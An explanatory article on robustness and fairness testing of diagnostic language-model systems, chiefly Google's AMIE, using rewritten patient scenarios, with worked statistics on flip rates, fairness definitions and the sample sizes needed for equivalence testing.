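# Testing Diagnostic AI with Rewritten Patient Scenarios: Robustness and Fairness

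## How rewriting a patient tests a medical AI

Medical AI systems built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, can take a patient's history, suggest diagnoses and advise on what to do next. One common way to test them is to take a patient scenario (a written description of someone's symptoms, history and circumstances), change something that should make no medical difference, and check whether the diagnosis and advice stay the same. Researchers use the term augmentation for making new test scenarios from existing ones while trying to keep the clinical facts fixed. The axis of a rewrite is the kind of thing it changes, such as personality, demographics, or the wording and minor details of the history. Developers read stable results as a sign of robustness, meaning that the system copes with ordinary variation among patients, and of fairness,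 meaning that it does not treat people worse because of who they are. How well stable results support either conclusion depends on what the tester changed and measured.

Suppose a 52-year-old man writes to an online clinic. He has had a steady pain under his right ribs since last night, and it spreads to the shoulder blade. It started after a heavy dinner, he has vomited twice, and his temperature is 38.3 °C. He had two shorter attacks during the summer. The most likely diagnosis is acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, and a doctor should examine him today.

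Suppose a tester rewrites the patient to be anxious. He now asks three times whether it could be cancer and tells his story at length and out of order, but the facts are the same. The tester hopes the AI will give the same diagnosis and level of urgency. The tone of its replies may well change, and probably should.

Another rewrite makes the patient a woman and leaves every symptom alone. Gallstones are commoner in women, so a careful system might become slightly surer of its diagnosis. The gallbladder should not slip down the list, and the advice should not turn into "wait a few days". (If the pain were low in the abdomen and the woman were thirty, the answer ought to change, because pregnancy outside the womb would become a possibility.)

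Finally, the tester changes the timeline slightly, so that the pain started after a late lunch and the earlier attacks came in spring. The tester hopes this change does not affect the AI's answer at all.

### From scenario to score

The tester knows the correct diagnosis of the base scenario but leaves it out of the text. The difficulty of the case can strongly affect the test's result. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten language model configurations 1,152 short descriptions of patients who might have anorexia nervosa. Half of the descriptions clearly met the diagnostic criteria, and the models diagnosed anorexia in practically all of them, whoever the patient was. The other half described the same themes more vaguely. The models diagnosed anorexia in only 23.6% of these, and the patient's stated race and sex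 affected the diagnosis. A tester who used only the clear-cut descriptions would have reported near-perfect stability.

The rewriting can be mechanical. McCalla and colleagues put gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and urban or rural residence in a header and kept the clinical text below it identical within each pair. The result is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ only in the feature under test. A header can't convey a personality, which affects every sentence, but a language model can rewrite the whole scenario. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) used a language model this way for AMIE, Google's diagnostic dialogue system, in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*.

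Free rewriting can change the clinical facts, a risk that the header method avoids. The model doing the rewriting may omit the fever, or turn "since last night" into "for some time". Somebody therefore has to compare the versions fact by fact. If the clinical facts differ, a different diagnosis may be correct, and the same diagnosis may be a mistake.

The system being tested then receives each version and returns a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Saab and colleagues used k values of 1, 3 and 10. The choice of k limits which differences a tester can notice. If the correct diagnosis is cholecystitis and the system ranks it first for the man but third for the woman, the difference lowers top-1 accuracy but not top-3 accuracy.

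A system can also diagnose a patient correctly but recommend the wrong care, so a thorough tester separately scores allocation, meaning the urgency, tests and referrals that the system assigns. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies of demographic bias, 22 of which found some, and warned that journals publish null results less often. Among the 24, Andreadis and colleagues found no significant racial bias in GPT-4's diagnoses, but it recommended urgent care more often to older people. This difference may be medically justified or may be bias, but a test that scored only diagnosis would have missed it.

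Doctors would take too long to read thousands of transcripts, so testers often use an auto-rater, a language model that scores each consultation against set criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an auto-rater agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges between patients and an AI assistant at two Mayo Clinic sites. That is good agreement by most standards, but it leaves disagreement on about 7% of exchanges, and the effects that rewrite tests look for can be that small or smaller.

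### One question or a whole consultation

The simplest form of the test is the vignette, in which the system gets the full description at once, including symptoms, history and examination results, and answers one question about it. In a dialogue, the system gets only the opening complaint. A patient agent, which is a language model instructed to play the patient, has the rest of the scenario and reveals it in reply to questions. The system won't learn about earlier attacks, for example, unless it asks about them.

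Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI’s clinical communication skills* reports that four language models did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. The test used 2,000 vignettes across 12 medical specialties, with one AI agent playing the patient and another grading the final diagnosis. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports the same drop on neurosurgical board questions and attributes it to the need to ask the right questions in the right order during a conversation.

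A vignette states the anxious man's fever, however agitated the prose around it. In a dialogue, his worries may take up the conversation so that nobody asks about fever. A vignette can hardly test this effect, which is the main way a personality might do harm. But a pair of vignettes is much easier to interpret than a pair of dialogues. Once two dialogues diverge at the second question, they contain different facts, and the tester cannot attribute every later difference to the patient's sex or mood without running each version many times.

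### Actors in hospital gowns, place names in tweets

The method is older than medical AI. In the 1990s, American hospital records showed that black people and women underwent fewer heart procedures, but patients in such records also differ in symptoms, insurance and preferences. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, tried to isolate the doctors' contribution to these differences in treatment. They hired eight actors, one for each combination of black or white, male or female, and 55 or 70 years old. The actors recorded the same three scripts about chest pain, with identical gowns, hand movements and camera positions. Combining these recordings with two levels of coronary risk and three stress-test results gave 144 possible cases. Each of 720 primary care doctors watched one patient and decided whether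 to refer them for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. By coincidence, they also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. Schulman and colleagues reported each gap as an odds ratio of 0.6, and news reports said that women and black people were 40% less likely to be referred.

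The referral rates were 84.7% and 90.6%, a ratio of 0.93, so referral was about 7% less likely for the lower group, not 40%. The figure of 0.6 is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, which gives about 5.5 (84.7/15.3) for the lower group and 9.6 (90.6/9.4) for the higher. The two kinds of ratio differ widely when an event is common. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch made this point in the same journal that July, and Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarizes their other two objections. First, the doctors had referred 91% of white men, of black men and of white women, so only black women, at 78%, were referred less often. Second, the study had assumed without grounds that catheterization was the better care. According to California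 Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, the journal's editors took responsibility for the overinterpretation, and Schulman's team conceded that the odds ratios had probably confused people.

A sizeable gap for black women remains, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the four percentages. The test for an interaction between race and sex gave a p-value of 0.06, just missing the usual threshold for significance, and two actresses played all the black women in the study, so their performances could have contributed to the gap. Changing the header of a written case avoids that problem, but odds ratios are still misread. McCalla and colleagues report that the models were "over 6 times more likely" to diagnose depression in black patients than in white ones, based on an odds ratio of 6.09. If a model diagnosed depression in 30% of white patients, that ratio would correspond to about 72%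 of black patients, which is 2.4 times the rate and would still be a very large effect.

The method also draws on software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a procedure for testing language programs by their behaviour. One of its test types, the invariance test, makes a change that should not affect the output and counts how often the output changes anyway. For example, they swapped place names in tweets to airlines ("Cuba" for "Canada", say) and checked whether a program still rated each tweet as equally positive or negative. Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of these tests and Microsoft's failed 7.0%. Another type, the directional expectation test, makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for instance, should not make the rating more positive. The medical counterpart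 is a change to a patient's case that should change the diagnosis.

Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering. Its advantage is that the tester needs to know only how two answers should relate, not which answer is right. But a program that diagnosed everyone with a viral infection would pass every invariance test, so medical testers need to measure accuracy as well.

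### Average, flip rate and direction

Each of Schulman's doctors saw a single patient, so the study could compare only averages. It could not show which doctors would have made another decision if the same patient had looked different. With software, a tester can run both versions of every case through the same system and measure three quantities.

Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. After a rewrite, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right.

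| | Correct after the rewrite | Wrong after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 10 |

The average score is 80% both times, even though ten patients lost a correct diagnosis. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, is at least 20%. It could be as high as 30%, because the system may have moved from one wrong diagnosis to another in the ten cases it got wrong both times. Some flips would occur even if the scenario were unchanged, since language models can answer differently when asked the same thing twice. Testers estimate that share with a paraphrase baseline, the amount of change that harmless rewording causes.

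Direction is the balance between gains and losses. Ten of each looks like noise, and McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, supports that reading. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which here gives zero. With 18 losses and 2 gains, the flip rate would be the same, but the test result would be 12.8, far above the 3.84 that chance alone exceeds about one time in twenty.

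The direction of a change has to be defined by the feature under test, though, and comparing answers before and after the rewrite may not do that. Suppose the tester rewrites 50 of the 100 base patients from men to women and the other 50 from women to men, and that all ten losses fall in the first group and all ten gains in the second. Average accuracy is still 80% both before and after the rewrite, but in all twenty changed cases the system was right about the man and wrong about the woman. When the same answers are sorted by sex, accuracy is 90% for the male versions and 70% for the female ones.

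### Two meanings of fairness

A gap of that kind is what Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, meant to rule out. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, A = a)$$

for every possible decision $y$ and every other group $a'$. Here $A$ is the person's group, which is in fact $a$, and $x$ stands for the other observed facts about them. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the decision the system would reach if the group were $a'$ and the person's unobserved background stayed as it is. Both sides describe the same individual. On the right, only the group has changed, along with whatever the group causes.

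Group fairness compares different people, namely the actual patients in each group. It has several versions. The one that fits diagnosis best is equality of opportunity:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1)$$

Here $Y = 1$ means the patient has the disease, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the system diagnoses it. The formula requires the system to catch the same share of true cases in both groups.

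A system can meet either requirement and fail the other. Suppose a system ignores sex and catches a disease in 90% of sick patients under 60 but only 70% of older ones. Changing a patient's sex would not change their age, so the system would give the same answer. But if half of a clinic's sick men and three quarters of its sick women are over 60, the system catches 80% of the men and 75% of the women. Another system might catch 80% of both groups, even though twenty in every hundred sick women would get a different answer if they were men. Ten of those women are missed but would be diagnosed as men, and the other ten are diagnosed but would be missed.

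Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the two coincide under some conditions, which depend on how the data arose. Their results assume that group membership has no effect of its own on the outcome. That assumption fails for a disease whose risk really depends on sex.

Changing only a patient's stated group can miss unfairness that arises through the consequences of belonging to that group. Kusner and colleagues change the group and let its consequences change too. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars, which people of one race buy more often without having more accidents. The insurer doesn't use race, so swapping the race on the form would change nothing, but the same driver, had they been of another race, might have bought a different car and paid less. How much else to change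 is unsettled. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a black defendant called Bob would have grown up in the same neighbourhood if he had been white, and they leave the question open. McCalla and colleagues describe their matched pairs as a way to put counterfactual fairness into practice, which is accurate for the stated label. However, a model that gave worse advice to people from a certain postcode, or to people who describe pain in a certain way, would pass such a test whenever both members of the pair shared the postcode and the description.

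## Google's AMIE test: personality, demographics and small changes of history

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat, ranks possible diagnoses and proposes what to do next. The first version handled only text. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, developed it using simulated consultations and found that it diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. The version Google later tested on rewritten patient scenarios also lets patients send photographs of their skin, electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and documents such as blood test reports. Saab and Freyberg (2025) announced this multimodal version in *AMIE gains vision* on 1 May 2025.

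### How AMIE conducts a consultation

Multimodal AMIE consists of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's publicly available general-purpose model, and a program that controls what the model does at each point of the conversation. Saab and colleagues tried giving the model extra medical training but dropped it because, although it helped with ECGs, it brought no substantial advantage overall.

The program leads the model through three phases. In the first, history taking, AMIE fills in a profile of the patient's main complaint, symptoms, medications, age, sex, race, and medical, family and social history. It also keeps a list of missing information and a provisional differential diagnosis, which it does not show the patient. The program repeatedly prompts the model to judge whether it has enough information for a reasonable differential. If it doesn't, the model writes a question to fill one of the gaps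 or asks for a picture. In one consultation that Saab and colleagues print, a woman described itchy red spots in a line on her hands. AMIE's hidden notes already listed scabies first and recorded that there was no photograph. AMIE asked for one, and then asked whether her husband, who had also begun to itch, had a similar rash.

In the second phase, diagnosis and management, AMIE asks a few more questions to support or rule out the conditions on its list, presents five to ten of these conditions with the evidence for each, and explains which tests and treatments it recommends. In the third phase, follow-up, it answers the patient's remaining questions. After the chat, AMIE completes a questionnaire with its final differential diagnosis, its management plan, and whether the patient needs a video call or an in-person visit.

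Rewriting a patient scenario could affect this process at several points. The profile includes sex and race, so both are in the model's input when it generates later questions and diagnoses. The model also determines when it has enough information, so it might stop too early with a patient who gives long answers containing little useful information.

The best-known result for multimodal AMIE comes from a separate study by Saab and colleagues, in which actors played 105 scenarios, each once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians. The order was random, and the actors weren't told which was which. (The number of actors is 25 in the abstract and 20 in the methods section.) Three specialists rated each of the 210 consultations. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and the specialists rated AMIE higher on 7 of 9 measures of handling pictures. It also did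 better on 29 of the 32 other measures. This study compares AMIE with doctors on a fixed set of patients, whereas the rewriting test compares AMIE with itself and involves no actors or doctors.

### The simulated consultations

For the rewriting test, Saab and colleagues used the simulation in which they had developed the system, starting from four collections of medical material. SCIN and PAD-UFES-20 contain photographs of skin conditions and record facts about the patients, such as age, sex and symptoms. Members of the public contributed SCIN's photographs through Google Search. The third collection, PTB-XL, contains ECGs but gives only the patient's age and sex, so Gemini searched the web and generated fictional symptoms, risk factors and a medical history to fit the condition shown on the ECG. For the fourth, outside clinical partners made up patients and their documents.

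Gemini 2.0 Flash then turned each set of facts into a patient scenario. A scenario specifies how the patient opens the conversation, what they reveal only if asked, what worries them and what they want to ask the doctor. It leaves out the diagnosis.

A patient agent played the patient, with instructions to follow the scenario strictly and answer truthfully in the short, casual sentences people use in online chats. It also had rules about politeness and about not revealing too much information at once. So even before any rewriting, AMIE was dealing with a fairly cooperative patient. AMIE and the patient agent took turns until the conversation ended naturally or reached a maximum length.

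The auto-rater, also Gemini 2.0 Flash, had access to the correct diagnosis and scored each consultation on six metrics. Three were top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy, with synonyms of the correct diagnosis counting as correct. Two were ratings from 1 to 5 of how well AMIE gathered information and how appropriate its management plan was. The last was a yes-or-no judgement of whether AMIE had hallucinated, for example by mentioning a symptom that the patient never reported or a drug that does not exist. Urgency had no separate score, but the auto-rater was supposed to consider it when rating the plan, including whether AMIE sent emergencies to hospital.

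Saab and colleagues report these scores for AMIE on scenarios that nobody had rewritten:

| Source of scenarios | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 | Information gathering (1–5) | Management plan (1–5) | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs (PAD-UFES-20) | 84% | 85% | 90% | 4.05 | 4.18 | 0% |
| Skin photographs (SCIN) | 54% | 61% | 74% | 4.02 | 3.89 | 1% |
| Clinical documents | 98% | 98% | 98% | 4.17 | 4.57 | 4% |
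| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 28% | 44% | 61% | 4.03 | 3.64 | 1% |

Nearly all the document cases were easy for AMIE, and most of the ECG cases were hard. As with the eating disorder descriptions, rewriting a case that leaves no room for doubt may have little effect. The information-gathering score hardly varies. When Saab and colleagues removed the controlling program and left the model with only instructions specific to each medical field, top-1 accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the source, but information gathering fell by at most 0.17 points.

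Another of their experiments suggests that the patient's words did affect the diagnosis. When the model diagnosed from the pictures alone, without the conversation, its accuracy was lower for all four sources. A rewrite that spoiled the conversation could therefore have lowered accuracy.

### Checking the auto-rater

Saab and colleagues tested whether the auto-rater's judgements resembled those of doctors, using consultations from the earlier text-only study, which several specialists had rated. For each consultation, they randomly picked one specialist as the "anchor" and another as the "alternative". They then compared the auto-rater's and the alternative's rankings of the consultations with the anchor's. The auto-rater agreed with the anchor about as well as the alternative did, and clearly better than chance.

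The check covered information gathering, management plans and hallucination, but not diagnostic accuracy, where the auto-rater has the easier task of matching a list against a known answer. It also tested only rankings, so it would not detect an auto-rater that gave every consultation one point too many. That error would cancel out in a comparison of original and rewritten patients. A greater concern is that the specialists may not have agreed closely with each other, in which case their level of agreement would be easy to match. The consultations in the check also contained no pictures.

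Later AMIE papers are more cautious about automatic scoring. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) asked another Gemini model to choose between AMIE's management plans and reference plans. It preferred AMIE's in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on how AMIE had produced them, which the team attributed to auto-raters' known tendency to favour machine-written text. This bias would inflate a comparison between AMIE and doctors much more than a comparison of AMIE with itself. Random variation is a bigger problem for the rewriting test. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that their simulated patients behave slightly differently from run to run and that their auto-raters do not always give the same consultation the same score.

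### The three axes

Saab and colleagues rewrote the scenarios along three axes, which they call personality, demographic and semantic. The invented examples below all start from the same patient, a 45-year-old white joiner with an itchy red ring on his forearm. The ring appeared three weeks ago and has a scaly edge and a clear centre. A steroid cream eased the itch, but the ring kept spreading. If the doctor asks about animals, the patient mentions that he got a kitten last month. He has a photograph of the ring. The diagnosis is ringworm, a fungal infection that people can catch from cats.

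**Personality.** The Big Five, a standard model in psychology, describes people by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and get upset). Prompts gave the patient agent a random combination of high and low traits to act out. If each trait is either high or low, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible personalities.

In this invented example, the joiner is now high in neuroticism and extraversion and low in conscientiousness. He opens by asking whether this is Lyme disease, which can also cause a ring-shaped rash, and describes at length how ill it made a friend of his. When AMIE asks when the ring appeared, he answers "ages ago, a few weeks maybe". When it asks about animals, he complains about the neighbour's dog. The kitten is still in his scenario, but AMIE has to ask another question to find out about it.

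The personality prompts keep the medical facts the same but change how the patient agent behaves, which can change what AMIE hears. Saab and colleagues expected personality to affect the tone of the conversation and possibly the amount and order of the information, which makes this axis a test of interviewing. However, they report one result for all the personalities together, so a reader cannot tell whether AMIE did worse with anxious patients, for instance, than with calm ones.

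**Demographics.** A language model changed details such as the patient's sex, gender and race, and a second language model checked that the medical condition was still plausible for the new patient. For example, the second model was meant to reject an endometriosis case if the patient had been changed to a man with no womb. Saab and colleagues describe these changes as a test of fairness.

In this invented example, the patient is now a 45-year-old black woman. She is still a joiner, and the ring, the cream and the kitten are the same.

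Ringworm on dark skin often looks brown or grey instead of red, so if the patient's race is changed to black, "red ring" may no longer be the right description. If the photograph stays the same, AMIE receives a description of a black patient with a picture of a white man's forearm. Saab and colleagues describe changing details in the scenario but do not mention changing any pictures. If the pictures stayed the same, the test measured how AMIE responds to a stated race and could not show how well it recognises the same disease on darker skin. SCIN includes a wide range of skin tones, but comparing accuracy across them would be a different test because it would compare different patients.

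**Small changes of history.** On the semantic axis, a language model reworded symptoms, described the timeline differently, or added minor details of family or social history. These changes were meant to imitate how real people remember and report things a little differently each time. A second model again checked that the result fitted the patient's condition.

In an invented example, the ring is "scratchy" instead of "itchy" and appeared "around the start of the month" instead of "three weeks ago". The joiner has recently moved house, and his sister has hay fever.

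Filtering on this axis is harder than it might seem, because a new detail can be compatible with the correct diagnosis and still make another one more likely. If the joiner's sister had psoriasis, that wouldn't contradict a diagnosis of ringworm, but psoriasis runs in families and causes scaly patches, so a careful doctor would consider it more likely than before. Saab and colleagues prompted for details that were "plausible but non-critical", which should have kept most such cases out. They don't mention having a doctor read the rewritten scenarios to check.

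### The comparison and its result

AMIE interviewed the rewritten patients, and the same auto-rater scored the consultations. Saab and colleagues then compared each of the three rewritten sets with the original set on all six metrics, for a total of 18 comparisons. They plotted the averages with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which involves drawing many random samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and measuring how much the average varies among them.

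To test for differences they used the two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which asks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than scores in another. It compares every consultation in the first group with every consultation in the second. If there are $m$ rewritten and $n$ original consultations, then

$$\frac{U}{mn} = P(\text{rewritten scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both score the same})$$

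where the probabilities refer to one consultation drawn at random from each group. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. For a metric with only two values, such as top-1 accuracy, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{U}{mn} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\text{rewritten}} - p_{\text{original}}}{2}$$

where each $p$ is the share of correct diagnoses. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would give 0.45.

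For accuracy, the test depends only on the difference between two averages and does not pair each rewritten patient with the original. In the earlier example, where ten patients lost a correct diagnosis and ten others gained one, $U/mn$ is exactly 0.5.

Saab and colleagues found "no significant drops" in AMIE's diagnostic accuracy, information gathering or management plan quality for any of the three kinds of change, and hallucinations remained rare. They describe its performance as "highly consistent" between the original and rewritten scenarios.

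Saab and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from this in some parts of the paper than in others. In the results section, they write that the stability "indicates AMIE's robustness" to variations that make no clinical difference. In the appendix that describes the test, they add that it "suggests a degree of resilience" relevant to possible use with real patients. They are most cautious in the discussion, where they call the metrics "largely stable", the tests "initial steps", and the findings preliminary but encouraging. They write there that "further research and real-world validation are necessary" before anyone can count on reliable and equitable performance across diverse populations. The cautious version fits the evidence best, because a non-significant difference does not by itself show that the scores are practically the same.

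The published details make it hard to conclude more than that. The averages appear as bars in a chart, and the text gives neither their values nor any p-values. Saab and colleagues do not state how many scenarios they rewrote, how many versions of each they made, or how many the filters rejected. They also do not state whether they ran each scenario more than once or whether all four sources of scenarios went into the test. Without the number of consultations, a reader cannot work out how large a drop the test would have been likely to detect.

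The paper also omits some results that would bear directly on fairness. It reports no flip rate and no paraphrase baseline, although the semantic axis comes close to one. It also gives no separate scores for men and women or for patients of different races, so it compares rewritten patients with original ones but not one group with another. Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps by repeating the test, since Google has kept the code and prompts private, citing the safety risks of unmonitored medical use.

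### Later AMIE studies

*Nature Medicine* published a version of the multimodal paper in 2026, according to the reference list of Nagda and colleagues. Google's newer AMIE studies have mostly addressed other questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a trial with real clinic patients.

The rewriting test most closely resembles the scenarios that Liévin and colleagues used to compare AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. They cover 50 conditions with two scenarios each. In one scenario of each pair, the patient gives inconsistent information, has several diseases at once, or both. These pairs resemble original and rewritten patients, but the complicated scenario is deliberately harder, so a lower score on it would not necessarily indicate a fault. Inconsistent information is also much harder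 to handle than a slightly different timeline.

In a simulated rerun of that study, Liévin and colleagues kept the patients the same while varying the AI doctor, testing twelve combinations of model and controlling program on 100 scenarios with three visits each. With the full program, an auto-rater scored 72% of management plans as appropriate when AMIE ran on its specially trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 94% when it ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash without special training. Replacing the model alone can evidently change AMIE's behaviour a great deal.

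Google has since replaced that system again. The version that Nagda and colleagues tested in August 2026 processes video and audio of patients and runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each actor's sex to the scenario and report no test with rewritten patients in their main results. They did run each of 500 short automated tests four times for every version of the system they compared, which helps to separate real differences from random variation. The published stability result comes from a text-chat system running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. To claim the same stability for the video system, a developer would have to repeat the test with voices and faces, which also convey a patient's age, sex and race.

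## What AMIE's unchanged scores can and cannot establish

There are good reasons to take AMIE's stable scores seriously. Saab and colleagues tested whole consultations, scored several outcomes and varied the patients in three distinct ways. Because programs simulate the patients and rate the consultations, a developer can easily repeat the test whenever the system changes, which would be impractical with actors and specialists.

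The test would probably also have exposed a large failure. The number of consultations is unknown, but suppose there were 100 with the original patients and 100 with rewritten ones. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 84% of cases on one collection of skin photographs. If rewriting the patients had cut that to 67%, an ordinary significance test would have detected the drop about four times in five. A drop that large is therefore unlikely if the real test had at least that many consultations.

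Calling AMIE "robust" and "fair" is a stronger claim than saying its scores did not change. Whether the scores support that claim depends on how small a drop the test could detect, which patients it compared, which cases it left out and how reliable the rater is.

### How large a drop could have gone unnoticed

With 100 separate consultations in each set and a true accuracy of 84% in both, the 95% confidence interval on the difference extends this far in each direction:

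$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

So even if both sets scored exactly 84%, the data would be compatible with anything from a 10-point drop to a 10-point gain. A real drop of 10 points would mean one more wrong first diagnosis for every ten patients, and a significance test on samples of this size would miss it about 59% of the time. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If none of 100 consultations contained a hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

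A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict it. Small studies rarely have enough data to do so, so their results tend to look reassuring. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester sets an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference that would still count as unimportant, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Non-inferiority testing only requires ruling out that the new condition is worse by more than the margin.

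The distinction is familiar from drug trials but uncommon in AI research. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed (smaller and cheaper) language model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 included a numerical margin stated in advance.

The number of consultations needed to rule out a drop is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \, V}{m^2}$$

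Here $m$ is the margin. The value $z_{\alpha} = 1.645$ keeps the risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority to at most 5%, and $z_{\beta} = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if there is truly no difference. $V$ measures how much the results vary. For two separate sets of patients at 84% accuracy, $V = 2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.269$. With a margin of 5 points, each set needs 665 consultations.

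A tester needs far fewer cases when comparing each rewritten patient with their own original. Each matched pair scores −1 for a lost diagnosis, +1 for a gained one and 0 for no change, so $V$ is the share of pairs that change. If 10% change, 248 pairs are enough. The rewritten AMIE scenarios came from the originals, so this analysis should have been possible.

| Drop to rule out | Separate consultations, per set | Pairs, if 10% change | Pairs, if 20% change |
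|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 665 | 248 | 495 |
| 3 points | 1,847 | 687 | 1,374 |
| 2 points | 4,155 | 1,546 | 3,092 |

The 10% is a guess, but a plausible one. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added each of six demographic prefixes to the same medical exam questions. Across 5,400 comparisons with the unprefixed question, 20.3% of answers changed, and even for the most stable model the figure was 16.0%. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy, so the share that matters for the formula would be lower.

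All the numbers in the table assume independent consultations, correct scoring and a true difference of zero. The last assumption is generous. If rewriting really costs AMIE 2 points, ruling out a 5-point drop takes about 1,940 consultations per set instead of 665. Ruling out a 5-point gain as well, which full equivalence requires, takes 921 per set or 343 pairs. (Singh's published tables use 0.842 for this two-sided case too, which gives a 60% chance of success, not 80%.)

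With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. Four language models scored detectably differently on the English and Korean versions of the puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026). The differences were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10, so the paper calls the two versions equivalent in practice. That margin may be fine for puzzles, but for diagnoses it would allow one more error in every ten patients, and for missed emergencies even 2 points might be too many. Somebody with clinical judgement has to choose the margin, preferably before seeing the results.

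### Gains and losses that cancel out

The next problem affects the fairness claim in particular, and a larger sample would not fix it. Saab and colleagues compared rewritten patients only with the originals, so gains for one group could hide losses for another, as in the earlier example of men and women. Suppose AMIE correctly diagnosed 252 of 300 original patients (84%), and the rewriting then made 100 of them black, 100 Asian and 100 white.

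| Rewritten patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 76 of 100 | 76% |
| Asian | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| White | 92 of 100 | 92% |
| All | 252 of 300 | 84% |

The overall score is unchanged, but the rate of correct diagnosis is 16 percentage points higher for white patients than for black patients. Neither a significance test nor an equivalence test on the overall score would detect this gap.

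In the case of two groups, one can work out how much of a gap the comparison would pick up. Let $w$ be the share of women among the original patients and $w'$ their share among the rewritten ones. If accuracy depends on the patient's stated sex and on nothing else that the rewriting changed, then

$$\text{change in average accuracy} = (w' - w) \times (\text{accuracy for women} - \text{accuracy for men})$$

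If half the original patients and 60% of the rewritten ones are women, a 10-point lower score for women reduces the average by only 1 point. Ruling out a 1-point drop would take more than 16,000 consultations per set. If the share of women stays the same, the average doesn't change, however biased the system is. Comparing the male and female versions of each scenario would measure the full 10-point gap.

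An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. If accuracy falls by 20 points for 5% of the rewritten patients and stays the same for the rest, the average falls by only one point. Combining traits can produce groups this small. In Schulman and colleagues' study of doctors, for example, separate averages by race and by sex made a gap that affected black women appear to affect black men and white women too.

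Gains and losses often cancel out, at least among individual answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Such changes may be harmless noise, depending on who gains and who loses. Saab and colleagues could show this by publishing AMIE's scores for each group of patients.

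### What the filter removes and what the edits leave alone

A language model discarded rewritten scenarios in which the patient's demographics did not fit the disease. Some check is necessary, but this also limits which errors the test can find. A patient's sex or race is most likely to mislead a doctor when a disease is much more common in one group. Men do get breast cancer and lupus, but a system that associates these diseases with women may miss them in men. If the filter has the same bias, it may discard those cases as implausible, and AMIE will not be tested on them.

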